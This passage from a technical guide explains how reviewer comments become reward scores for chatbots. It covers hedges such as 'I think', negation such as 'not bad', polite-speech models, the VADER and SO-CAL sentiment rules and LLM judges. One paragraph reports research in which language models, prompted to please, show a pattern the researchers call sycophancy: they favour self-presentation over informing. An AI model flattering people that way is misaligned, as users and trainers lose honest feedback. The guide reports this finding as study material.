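After one comment, both readings of "I think" give −2.5. After nine, the noise reading gives −7.5 and the halved score gives −4.5. If nine people independently suspect that an answer is wrong, it probably is, and only the noise reading reflects this. The halved score can never go below −5, however many people agree. That limit makes sense for "somewhat wrong", because nine people who write it agree that the fault is moderate.

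The comments have to be independent. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they checked the same unreliable website, nine comments of "I think it's wrong" bring the estimate to only −3.75. If all the reviewers share the same error, the estimate stays at −2.5.

A reward model in effect pools many comments on similar answers, so the weight of each comment matters even though most chatbot answers receive at most one. A developer who fits the model by minimising squared errors should weight each comment in inverse proportion to its error variance. "I think it's wrong", with three times the error variance of "it's wrong", would then get a third of the weight. Halving the hedged comment's score instead would teach the reward model that the fault is half as bad.

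### When "I think" is only polite

People often say "I think" when they have no doubt. A teacher who writes "I think you've dropped a minus sign" has usually seen the error. According to *Hedging*, the linguist Janet Holmes found that women often used hedges to show solidarity with the listener rather than to express uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people hedge more when they address someone of higher status or discuss serious consequences. Hedging also protects speakers who turn out to be wrong. The linguist John Skelton doubted that the division between approximators and shields holds up in practice, and described it as a property of sentences more than of language in use.

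The objection is good, but it weakens the halved score more than the noise reading. If "I think" is pure politeness, the correct estimates are in the bottom row of the table, −5 after one comment and −9 after nine. The noise reading starts too close to zero but reaches −7.5 after nine comments and continues towards −10, whereas the halved score never reaches −5. So when a developer can't tell doubt from politeness, lowering the weight seems safer.

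If reviewers comment on code that has automatic tests, the developer can check whether "I think" signals doubt by comparing how often "I think it's wrong" and "it's wrong" are correct. If the rates are the same, "I think" doesn't signal doubt for these reviewers, and both comments should have the same weight.

Politeness does more harm when it affects approximators such as "a bit". A reviewer may call a useless answer "a bit off", and more comments won't help if all the reviewers understate. The developer needs some idea of how much people understate, and why.

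### Why "not bad" isn't "good"

Some of the clearest understatements use negation. In the YouGov survey, respondents gave "bad" an average of 2.60 out of 10 and "not bad" 5.13. A simple converter that handled "not" by reflecting a score across the midpoint of the scale would give "not bad" 7.40, which is higher than "good" at 6.92. It would also give "not terrible" 8.25, well above "very good", because "terrible" scored 1.75.

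The rule fails because "not" excludes only one part of the scale. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* that denying that Alex has blue eyes leaves every other eye colour possible. "Terrible" covers only the bottom of the scale, so "not terrible" literally allows anything from fairly bad to superb. The more extreme the word, the less its negation excludes, which makes "not terrible" fainter praise than "not bad". Listeners can also reason that a reviewer who thought the work excellent could easily have said so.

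People tend to read negated praise as more negative than its literal meaning, which linguists call negative strengthening. For example, "He's not brilliant" is literally true of someone of ordinary intelligence, but people can take it to mean that he is rather unintelligent. A converter therefore can't apply the same operation to "not good" and "not bad", and works better with a separate score for each common negated phrase.

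### A model of polite speech

Yoon and colleagues use the same kind of speaker-and-listener model as Lassiter and Goodman to explain why someone would choose an uninformative phrase like "not terrible". In their example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann privately rates it from 0 to 3 hearts. She can say that it was, or wasn't, "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing", which gives her eight possible replies.

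The model starts with a literal listener, who knows what the words mean but doesn't consider why Ann chose them:

$$P_{L_0}(s\mid w)\;\propto\;\mathcal{L}(w,s)\,P(s)$$

Here s is the number of hearts, w is the reply, and 𝓛(w, s) measures how well the reply literally fits that rating. P(s) is the prior probability of each rating, which is the same for all four.

The next step adds a simple speaker, who wants to inform this listener and also to please him:

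$$P_{S_1}(w\mid s,\varphi)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\alpha\big[\varphi\ln P_{L_0}(s\mid w)+(1-\varphi)\,\mathbb{E}_{L_0}[s]-C(w)\big]\Big)$$

The weight φ runs from 0 (only kindness matters) to 1 (only information matters). The logarithm rises with the probability the listener gives to the true rating. The expectation is the average number of hearts under the listener's beliefs. It represents kindness because the model assumes that Bob's pleasure rises in step with the hearts. C(w) penalizes longer replies, and α controls how reliably the speaker picks the best reply.

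A speaker with only these two goals has little reason to say "not terrible". The following example uses invented beliefs for the listener, ignores the penalty for longer phrases, and assumes that the poem deserves 0 hearts.

| Reply | Listener's probability of 0 hearts | Hearts the listener expects | Value when φ = 0.5 | Value when φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 85% | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
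| not terrible | 5% | 1.85 | −0.57 | 0.88 |
| amazing | 1% | 2.82 | −0.89 | 1.33 |

With these numbers, "terrible" scores highest when the balance is even, and "amazing" scores highest when the preference for kindness is strong. "Not terrible" doesn't score highest at any value of φ, and a penalty for the extra word would lower its score further.

The third step introduces a listener who wonders whether Ann is just being nice. He infers her rating and her priorities together:

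$$P_{L_1}(s,\varphi\mid w)\;\propto\;P_{S_1}(w\mid s,\varphi)\,P(s)\,P(\varphi)$$

If Ann tells a poet that his poem was "terrible", he can conclude that it was bad and that she wasn't trying to please him. "Amazing" is harder to interpret, because she might say it if the poem was good or if she wanted to be kind. "Not bad" could be her honest opinion of a decent poem or a kind way to describe a poor one.

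Finally, the full model gives Ann a third goal, which concerns what this listener will think of her:

$$U(w)=\omega_{\text{inf}}\ln P_{L_1}(s\mid w)+\omega_{\text{soc}}\,\mathbb{E}_{L_1}[s]+\omega_{\text{pres}}\ln P_{L_1}(\varphi\mid w)-C(w)$$

The three ω weights set how much she values informing Bob, pleasing him, and presenting herself well. For self-presentation, φ is the mixture of honesty and kindness she wants him to see in her. She chooses each reply with probability proportional to exp(αU). If she wants to appear both honest and kind, she is more likely to say "not terrible", because neither pure bluntness nor pure flattery would explain it. If she wants to appear purely honest, the model predicts she will be harsher than someone who simply is honest.

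A converter is like the suspicious listener. According to Yoon and colleagues, this listener strongly infers a social motive behind "not terrible," which makes the phrase more informative about a poem worth one heart. So a converter should probably score "not terrible" as mild criticism, even though the phrase literally fits good poems.

### Testing the model on people

Yoon and colleagues preregistered their analysis and tested the model on 202 people in the United States. Each participant read 12 scenarios, one for each combination of four ratings and three goals (informative, kind, or both). Participants chose what the speaker would say from two menus, one with "It was" and "It wasn't" and the other with the four adjectives.

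When the work was bad, participants used more negation if the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind than if the speaker had only one of those goals. The full model's predictions matched participants' choices with an r² of 0.97, but a version without the kindness goal reached 0.96. A high r² is easy to reach here because participants almost never chose certain replies, and any model that predicts those near-zero rates scores well.

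Yoon and colleagues therefore also compared the models using Bayes factors, which reflect how probable each model makes the data and penalise unnecessary flexibility. The data were at least 50,000 times more probable under the full model than under the next best. Only the full model reproduced the strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" when a speaker with both goals described the worst work.

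| Speaker's goal | Informing | Pleasing | Self-presentation | Projected φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Self-presentation has the largest weight in every row, even when the instructions asked only for accurate and informative feedback. Developers who tell reviewers to be frank may therefore still get comments that aren't literal.

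Developers still can't use the experiment to determine how much to subtract from the score of a polite comment. Participants chose from eight replies for a fictional speaker talking to someone with a personal stake in the work. A user correcting a chatbot has less reason to spare anyone's feelings. The weights may also vary by culture, and *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (2025) extends the model to British and American speakers.

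### When language models write the feedback

Some comments a converter reads may come from language models. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave Yoon and colleagues' scenarios to 11 models. The rank correlation with people's choices was 0.75 for GPT-4o, 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.11 for the small Llama-3.1-8B. The best-fitting open model also chose "wasn't terrible" for the worst work when the speaker wanted to be honest and kind.

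The models usually chose a single reply for each situation, while people spread their choices across several. The models also sometimes softened criticism when told only to be informative. With no stated goal, GPT-4o behaved almost exactly as it did under the informative goal (a correlation of 0.99), while Llama-3.3-70B behaved most as it did when given both goals (0.80). The same phrase from two models can therefore reflect different priorities, even when their instructions are identical.

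Zhao and Hawkins then let people and models write feedback freely. Human evaluators preferred the model's feedback to a person's in 66% of trials. Of the 1,248 responses, 527 evaluated the work with the kind of adjective phrase that Yoon and colleagues had studied, and only 35 of those used negation to be polite. A converter that handles "not terrible" correctly would still miss most polite criticism, because people can be polite in many other ways, such as praising one part of the work and leaving out the rest.

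Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, fitted the polite-speech model to the choices of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models' fitted weights much more than people's. When prompted to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, all three model families came to project kindness and put a high weight on self-presentation, but a low weight on informing or actually pleasing the listener. Murthy and colleagues had proposed this pattern as a signature of sycophancy. It became most pronounced when the models moved from no reasoning to a small reasoning budget.

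They also followed two open models through preference training. A dataset that emphasised truthfulness and instruction-following led to a higher weight on informing than one that emphasised helpfulness and harmlessness. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset.

Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, so their scores will not describe current systems well. The practical lesson will probably hold for longer. A developer who collects comments from a language model should test that model, with the actual prompt, on work of known quality before deciding what reward to assign when it says "not bad".

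### What "possible" and "likely" mean as numbers

Some shields seem to state a probability, as in "possibly wrong" or "very likely wrong". But people disagree too widely about these words for a comment's weight to be read directly from them. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The meaning also depends on the event. People take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it describes deafness than when it describes insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common. A reviewer's "possibly unsafe" and "possibly misspelled" may therefore need different numbers.

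Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, compared how 19 language models read expressions of probability with averages from 20 older studies of people. They asked each model ten times to place each of 11 expressions on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave nearly the same values to "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The human average for "possible" is a poor guide, since some people place it near zero and others near 50.

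The models also gave higher numbers than people to both "likely" and "unlikely". If the two words were exact opposites, their values would add up to 100. People's values add up to 85, and the models' to about 96. So a human reviewer's "unlikely to be correct" is not the exact opposite of "likely to be correct", just as "not bad" is not the exact opposite of "bad". A language model converting the feedback may treat the pair as more symmetrical than the reviewer does.

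Petridis and colleagues also asked each model to turn a number into a word and, in a separate query, to turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25, and four of the smaller models did worse. Asking for an explanation made most models more self-consistent but increased the differences between models. A developer can easily run this round-trip check on a proposed converter, although a model that passes may still give different numbers than people would.

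The meaning of a hedge depends on who wrote it as well as who reads it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, 2026) combined earlier surveys into a table of the numeric values people assign to 115 expressions. They then learned a second set of values from GPT-4o's answers to science questions, choosing the numbers that best predicted whether an answer containing each expression was correct.

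| Expression | Human value | Value learned from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

On these figures, GPT-4o's "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than its "very likely". The zero for "likely" probably doesn't hold for the word in general, and may come from a small number of examples. But the same problem appeared when Duan and colleagues used the human values to predict GPT-4o's errors on a set of school maths problems. The result was worse than chance (0.41 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5). Learned values raised it to about 0.6.

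In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in three open models. They measured how well a model's hedges matched the consistency of its answers across repeated attempts, on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Asking the models to express uncertainty produced scores of only 0.55 to 0.59. Training them on answers with suitable hedges raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79. Without evidence that a model's hedges match its consistency, a developer has little reason to give its "I think it's wrong" less weight than its "it's wrong".

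Duan and colleagues average the values when one answer contains several hedges, because listeners tend to do the same. Averaging would be the wrong way to combine probabilities from separate reviewers, even if each probability is accurate. Suppose nine reviewers each start from even odds that an answer is wrong, and each becomes 63% sure on independent evidence. Each reviewer's evidence multiplies the odds by 0.63/0.37, or about 1.7. Together they bring the odds to about 120 to 1, a probability above 99%, whereas averaging gives 63%.

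### Hedged praise

The arithmetic for commitment also applies to praise, with the signs reversed. If "correct" scores +10, nine independent comments of "I think it's correct" give an estimate of +7.5 under the noise reading. Approximators work the same way, so "somewhat helpful" should get a smaller positive score than "helpful".

Politeness explains hedged criticism better than hedged praise. When a poem is good, the honest reply is also kind, so Ann has no need to soften it. A hedge on praise is therefore better evidence of doubt or an unstated criticism. "I think the proof is correct" probably means that the reviewer hasn't checked every step. The main exception is a reviewer who habitually understates.

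Unhedged praise is harder to interpret than unhedged criticism, because a reviewer may write "amazing" out of kindness, while "terrible" has fewer explanations. A developer could therefore give praise a larger error variance than criticism. With variances of 75 and 25, one comment worth +10 and another worth −10 would produce an estimate of about −2.9 instead of 0. But if most reviewers are kind, their errors will all be upward and won't average out, so the developer also has to lower the score for praise.

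Hedges on praise are less trustworthy when a language model wrote the comment. Zhao and Hawkins found that models hedged and used indirect language more than people did, even in positive situations where people preferred compliments and expressions of interest. A model's "this seems fairly strong" may reflect its usual style more than any reservation about the work.

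## Scoring comments with a sentiment analyser

A sentiment analyser is a program that estimates how favourable or unfavourable a text is. Companies use sentiment analysers on product reviews and social media posts. They are a convenient way to convert comments into rewards because they are fast and already return a number. Many use a word list and a few fixed rules, so a developer can work out by hand why a comment received its score.

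### How VADER computes a score

Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built *VADER*, a well-known analyser of this kind, for social media. Ten people rated each of more than 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms from −4 to +4, and Hutto and Gilbert kept about 7,500 of them. "Good" averaged 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. The researchers asked raters to choose the score they thought most other people would choose, and paid them a bonus for matching the average. The word list therefore hides some of the disagreement that YouGov's survey found.

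The rules are in the program's code, which Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, publish as part of a popular Python library:

- An intensifier such as "very" directly before a word moves the word's value 0.293 further from zero. A weakening adverb such as "slightly" moves it 0.293 closer.
- A negation among the three preceding words multiplies the value by −0.74.
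- If the comment contains "but", the program halves the values before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5.
- Each exclamation mark, up to four, adds 0.292 to the size of the total.

The program adds up the adjusted values to get a total x, then squashes it into the range from −1 to 1:

$$\text{score}=\frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2+15}}$$

| Comment | Total before squashing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1.9 | 0.440 |
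| very good | 1.9 + 0.293 = 2.193 | 0.493 |
| great | 3.1 | 0.625 |
| not good | 1.9 × −0.74 = −1.406 | −0.341 |
| not very good | 2.193 × −0.74 = −1.623 | −0.386 |
| not great | 3.1 × −0.74 = −2.294 | −0.510 |
| horrible | −2.5 | −0.542 |
| not horrible | −2.5 × −0.74 = 1.85 | 0.431 |

Some of these scores are hard to defend. "Not great" scores almost as low as "horrible", and "not horrible" scores almost as high as "good". "Great" scores well above "very good", whereas YouGov's respondents rated "very good" slightly higher than "great".

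Hutto and Gilbert got the value 0.293 by writing variations of 30 tweets and asking 30 people to rate them. It is the amount by which adding an intensifier changed the average rating. VADER changes the score by this amount whatever the adjective, whereas the change from Cliff's multipliers depends on the adjective. VADER also uses the same amount for every adverb on its lists, so "very good" and "extremely good" get the same score. "Hardly" is on the same list as "slightly", so "hardly good" gets a favourable score of 0.38.

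The program adds up values, so the score also depends on how much a person writes. "Good structure, good examples, good tone" scores 0.83 if only the three uses of "good" count, far above the score for "great".

Hutto and Gilbert nevertheless report that VADER's scores for about 4,200 tweets had a correlation of 0.881 with the average of 20 human ratings, about the same as a single human rater's (0.888). That is a good result for such a simple program. But a program can correlate well with human ratings across tweets and still make large errors on particular phrases, including phrases that polite reviewers use, such as "not horrible".

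### Learning from a teacher's chat messages

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, used VADER to turn ordinary chat messages into rewards. In their game, a learner steers a robot around a screen for eight seconds, collecting coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner can't see these values, but a teacher can, and sends messages after each round. An object's colour determines whether it adds or subtracts points, and its shape determines how many. In one version, pink squares are worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3.

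They first recorded 104 pairs of people playing ten rounds each. They then built artificial learners that had to infer the value of each kind of object from the teacher's messages. For each message, a learner needs a sentiment score and a target, meaning the objects that the score is about. Sumers and colleagues multiplied VADER's score by 30 to get the sentiment, and distinguished three forms of feedback to find the target:

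| Form | Share of rounds | Example and score | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| evaluative | 63% | "Keep it up excellent" (+17) | what the learner just collected |
| imperative | 6% | "Top left would have been better" (+17) | the objects in the top-left corner |
| descriptive | 34% | "The light-blue squares are high valued" (+13) | blue squares |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some teachers used several forms in one round. A small classifier, trained on 685 labelled messages, identified the form. The learner then treated each message as a noisy measurement:

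$$\zeta\sim\mathcal{N}\left(\mathbf{f}^{\top}w,\ \sigma_\zeta^2\right)$$

Here ζ is the sentiment score, w lists the unknown value of each kind of object, and **f** gives each kind's share of the target. The expected sentiment is thus the average value of the objects the message is about. The learner's prior for each value has mean 0 and variance 25. The noise variance σ² is 0.5.

Suppose the learner collects three pink squares and one blue circle, and the teacher writes "Good job". VADER scores this message 0.44, which is multiplied by 30 to give 13.2. The target is 75% pink squares and 25% blue circles, and the update raises the estimates to about 15 for pink squares and about 5 for blue circles. The blue circle may be worth −2, but the learner can only discover this from other messages, such as one about a round in which it collected mostly blue circles.

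The target matters most for "Top left would have been better". This message criticises the learner's action, but its only opinion word, "better", is favourable. A converter that assigned the message's score to the learner's last action would reward the mistake with +17. Chatbot users write similar comments, such as "a table would have been better".

### Two additions to the literal reading

Sumers and colleagues call the learner described so far "literal". They also built a "pragmatic" learner with two more rules. Teachers often wrote just "pink circles" to mean that the learner should collect them, and VADER scores such messages as zero, so the first rule changes a neutral score to +15. The second rule is based on the assumption that teachers mention whatever is important, so after each message the learner lowers its estimates for everything the teacher didn't mention, using a score of −30.

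A third learner was a small neural network, trained on the recorded games to predict the objects' values directly from the teacher's words and the learner's actions. Sumers and colleagues tested all three on the recorded messages, then recruited 148 more people to teach them live. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds:

| Learner | Recorded messages | Live teacher |
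|---|---|---|
| literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| trained network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| human | | 44.3 |

In live play, the pragmatic learner beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points in Sumers and colleagues' statistical model (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). It came close to the human learners even though they, unlike the artificial learners, could also see their score after each round. The two rules helped most with descriptive messages. In a separate test on those alone, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 and the literal one 40.6.

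The +15 rule works in the game because a teacher who names an object usually wants the learner to collect it. Under this rule, "pink circles" even scores higher than "pink circles are good", which gets 13. In feedback on a chatbot's answer, a comment that says only "the second paragraph" is at least as likely to point out a problem as to praise something. A developer who copied the rule would therefore reward many complaints that contain no opinion words.

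### The hedge that VADER ignores

Sumers and colleagues also give the example "I think Yellow is bad", which scores −16. Under VADER's rules, "Yellow is bad" gets the same score, so the hedge on commitment has no effect. VADER drops one-letter words such as "I", and "think" is on neither its list of intensifiers nor its list of negations, which leaves only "bad" to count. The −16 implies that "bad" has a value of about −2.5, the same as "horrible", since −0.542 × 30 is −16.3. The hedge on degree has little effect, as "somewhat bad" would score −15.

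Keeping the score at −16 is defensible if the hedge instead lowers the message's weight, which the regression can do by raising σ². But Sumers and colleagues set σ² to 0.5 for every message, so a single message about one kind of object moves the estimate 98% of the way to the message's score. Tripling σ² for hedged messages would only reduce this to 94%. For hedges to have much effect, a developer would have to assume much more noise in all the messages.

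A hedge can also make VADER miss a negation. VADER checks for negations in the three words before a sentiment word, which Hutto and Gilbert report catches nearly 90% of negations that flip the polarity. "I don't think it's good" scores −0.34, because "don't" is three words before "good". "I don't think this answer is good" scores +0.44, because "don't" is five words before "good". Polite disagreements like this are easy to find among the negations VADER misses.

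### Negation as a reversal or a shift

In *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis*, Taboada, Brooke and colleagues (2011) compare two ways of scoring a negated word, reversing its score or shifting it a fixed distance towards the opposite side. Their analyser, SO-CAL, scores words from −5 to +5 and shifts negated words by 4. It also strengthens a word's score by 25% when "very" modifies it.

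| Phrase | Score without "not" | Reversal | Shift by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| not very good | 3.75 | −3.75 | −0.25 |
| not excellent | 5 | −5 | +1 |
| not sleazy | −3 | +3 | +1 |

Reversing the sign makes "not excellent" as bad as "atrocious", whereas the shift scores it as faint praise. The shift also gives "not sleazy" a more believable score, but it makes "not very good" almost neutral. VADER multiplies by −0.74, which is a weaker reversal with the same basic problem.

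Taboada and colleagues tested whether SO-CAL could tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, using 5,100 reviews. With all its other features turned on, it was right 78.74% of the time when negation shifted a word's score and 78.37% when negation reversed it, a difference of about 19 reviews. A long review contains many opinion words, so a mistake about one rarely changes the overall polarity. The choice probably matters much more for feedback, where "not excellent" may be the whole comment and the size of its score matters as well as its polarity.

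Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, measured the sentiment of negated phrases. They showed people four terms at a time and asked which was the most positive and which the most negative. A term's score is the share of times people chose it as most positive minus the share they chose it as most negative, on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, negation lowered favourable words by 0.926 and raised unfavourable ones by 0.791. Extreme words moved furthest, so the shift isn't fixed, but they moved much less than they would if negation reversed their scores.

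No rule based only on the word's score could fit the results, because the same negation affects similar words differently. The last two columns of the table apply each rule to the scores that people gave the single words, using the average drop of 0.926 for the shift:

| Word | Score alone | Score after "never" | Reversal predicts | Shift predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 0.598 | −0.112 | −0.598 | −0.328 |
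| good | 0.556 | −0.542 | −0.556 | −0.370 |
| better | 0.486 | 0.666 | −0.486 | −0.440 |

"Never better" is high praise, but both rules give it a negative score. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also found that "less" lowers the scores of favourable words by 0.835 on average, almost as much as a negation does. VADER groups "less" with "slightly", so it still gives "less good" a positive score.

Trained models can learn such phrases individually, but negation still causes errors. *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (2026) reports that review classifiers misclassified 16.8% of reviews with complex negation, compared with 7.9% of standard ones. They often labelled "not without its advantage" as unfavourable. VADER's rules would score the phrase as favourable if the word list rates "advantage" as favourable, because "not" and "without" each multiply the score by −0.74, for a combined factor of +0.55.

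Large language models are good at judging how favourable a whole text is. In *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026), four models not trained for the task scored between 87.1% and 93.3% on a measure of agreement with reference ratings. They are less reliable on negated questions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models gave the same answer after a question was negated in 37% to 71% of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

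Models may understand "not" and still give the wrong answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that open models have components that process negation correctly, but attention in later layers favours simple shortcuts and spoils the answer. Disabling those attention modules greatly improved accuracy. Results also vary between models of similar size. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) tested seven small open models on whether one statement follows from another. Three scored above 85% on every test, while the other four stayed below 60% when the statements described different events.

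These experiments used factual questions and logical inferences, which are harder in some ways than "not bad", a phrase that models have seen many times. A current model will probably get the polarity of common negated phrases right, but it is less certain to judge correctly how strong the sentiment is, or the polarity of longer constructions.

### Praise and blame in one comment

Hutto and Gilbert illustrate the "but" rule with "The food here is great, but the service is horrible". VADER halves the 3.1 for "great" and multiplies the −2.5 for "horrible" by 1.5, which gives a total of −2.2 and a score of −0.49. Putting the food last changes the score to +0.66. The second half of such a sentence often carries the main point, but a difference of 1.15 is a lot to infer from word order.

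The rule can also turn criticism into praise. In "Good start, but the code can be more efficient", the criticism contains no unfavourable word. If "efficient" had the same value as "good", VADER would raise that value because of "more" and again because the word follows "but". The comment would then score 0.74, higher than "great". SO-CAL avoids this by ignoring opinion words in a clause with a modal verb such as "can" or "should". It therefore ignores "great" in "This should have been a great movie", which VADER scores as praise.

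People often put complaints in favourable words. Taboada and colleagues partly corrected for this by increasing the weight of every unfavourable expression by 50%, which raised accuracy from 72.66% to 77.32%. Adding negation raised it less, from 66.04% to 68.35%. This is more evidence that rewards based on a plain count of favourable and unfavourable words will be too high.

Aspect-based sentiment analysis scores each part of the subject separately, so opinions of the food and the service no longer cancel out. Recent work, including the shared competition *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026), also grades the strength of each opinion. *The Classics at SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026) describes an entry in which a language model extracts the aspect, its category and the opinion phrase, and scores how pleasant and how intense the opinion is. The model does all this in one step because errors build up when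 separate programs handle each part.

Language models have made sentiment analysis much easier, but a bigger model isn't always better. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) reports that a specialised model with 395 million parameters outperformed models with 405 billion on most benchmarks. It also notes that customer feedback often contains mixed opinions that don't fit labels such as "positive" and "neutral".

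Even perfect aspect scores still have to be combined into one reward. If a comment praises an answer's accuracy and criticises its tone, the reward depends on how much each counts. A developer could set these weights by hand or estimate them from comments that come with an overall rating. Either way the trade-off is visible, whereas in VADER it depends on whether the praise or the criticism comes after "but".

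### Words about the topic

A word list doesn't distinguish an opinion about an answer from a description of the answer's subject. Taboada and colleagues found "death", "turmoil" and "war" twice each in one review, and point out that such repetition suggests a story about those things more than a complaint. Someone who asks a chatbot for a history of a war may use the same words when thanking it.

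Adding words to the list can make this worse. Taboada and colleagues found 228 opinion words in 50 movie reviews that were missing from SO-CAL's dictionaries. When they added these words, accuracy on those reviews fell by 4%. They think rarer words more often describe the plot than judge the film. But short texts often contain no listed words, as with 21% of the MySpace comments and 54% of the news headlines they tested. A developer has to decide what reward, if any, such a text should get.

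A trained classifier has a related problem, because it can learn associations that hold only in its training domain. Taboada and colleagues describe one trained on movie reviews that treated "writer", "plot" and "script" as unfavourable. It also treated "2" and "tv" as negative, because sequels and TV adaptations tend to get worse reviews. Such a classifier might penalise a chatbot for answering questions about television. They report that the accuracy of such classifiers can drop almost to chance in a new domain.

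Quotation causes similar errors. *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026) used VADER on health posts and found that it couldn't reliably determine whether a writer endorsed, rejected or only reported a claim. A user who writes "You called this drug perfectly safe" may be making a serious complaint, but the sentence repeats the chatbot's favourable words. SO-CAL ignores words in quotation marks, which helps only when users put quotation marks around the words they repeat.

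A language model can use the prompt and the answer to work out what a comment is about, so it should make fewer of these mistakes, but it still makes some. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025), a review of methods for detecting whether a writer supports or opposes something, describes two biases in language models. The emotional tone of a text affects the model's judgment of the writer's position, and the model may also be biased about the subject itself. A model with these biases would score a reviewer's calm approval of an essay on famine lower than the same approval of an essay on puppies.

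A developer can test whether a comment's topic affects its score by changing the topic and keeping the verdict fixed. "Your summary of the massacre is accurate" and "Your summary of the wedding is accurate" should get the same score, and so should the same two comments with "accurate" changed to "inaccurate". If the topic changes the score, training will teach the policy to steer conversations towards pleasant subjects.

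## Scoring with a language model as judge

A developer can also give a comment to a language model and ask for a number. The model needs no word list and no rules for "not" or "but". Showing that its numbers match what commenters meant is harder, partly because researchers have mostly tested language models on a different task.

### Grading an answer and reading a comment

An LLM judge usually grades an answer directly. When it converts feedback into a reward, it should instead score the commenter's opinion of the answer, even if its own grade would differ. If a user calls a flawless proof "a bit off", the reward should be mildly negative, even though the proof deserves full marks.

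Nearly all the experiments below concern grading. Their findings about how models produce numbers probably apply to converters too, since a model that mostly gives multiples of five when it grades essays is likely to do the same when it reads comments. Their accuracy figures are much less informative about converters, because the two tasks are difficult in different ways. Recognising "pretty good" as mild praise is easier than finding a gap in a proof, but a converter must also distinguish comments that differ by one word, which graders rarely need to do.

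A converter that sees the answer may grade it instead of just converting the comment into a score. To check for this, a developer can attach the same comment, such as "clear and correct", to a good answer and a bad one, and see whether the score changes. Hiding the answer prevents the converter from grading it, but makes a comment like "You called this drug perfectly safe" hard to interpret.

### Formats and ties

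*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of getting judgments from a language model. Three models judged 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts. They accepted or rejected each answer, rated it from 1 to 5, scored it from 0 to 100, compared it with one fixed answer to the same prompt, and compared every pair of answers in a tournament.

A 0–100 scale offers 101 scores, but the judges used only 33 to 37 of them, and between 75% and nearly 100% of their scores were multiples of five. Some scores were also much more common than others. To allow for this, Gondara and colleagues calculated an effective number of levels:

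$$\text{effective levels}=\frac{1}{P(\text{two random answers get the same score})}$$

If a judge used five scores equally often, two of its scores picked at random would match a fifth of the time. One judge's 0–100 scores matched 14.3% of the time, so its scale effectively had 7.0 levels (1/0.143).

| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|---|
| accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
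| 1 to 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |

By a related measure that gives rare scores more influence, the 0–100 scale has 9 to 12 levels. By either measure, it is two to three times as fine as the 1–5 scale, although it has about twenty times as many possible scores.

Accept-or-reject verdicts produce so many ties that a developer who keeps the best answer to each prompt has to make most choices partly at random. Some common statistics don't reflect this. Suppose the true order of three answers is a, b, c, and the judge accepts a and b. Kendall's τ_b, a rank correlation that adjusts for ties, is 0.82, even though the developer will pick the best answer only half the time. Without the adjustment, the correlation (τ_a) is 0.67. In the experiment, accept-or-reject had the highest τ_b of any format for two of the three judges.

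The tournament produced even fewer ties, but the order of the answers affected the results. In prompts with four answers, one judge chose the first-listed answer 67.5% of the time, and another chose the last-listed one 44.6% of the time. An unbiased judge would choose each position about 25% of the time. A developer who asks a judge which of two comments is more favourable should therefore ask with the comments in both orders.

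Gondara and colleagues then used one judge's scores to select training data for small models. The selected data usually beat randomly chosen data, but no scoring format clearly beat another according to more than one of the four models that evaluated the results. Accept-or-reject scored below the 1–5 scale in all 12 comparisons, so the formats may well differ, but the margins were too small for the experiment to confirm it.

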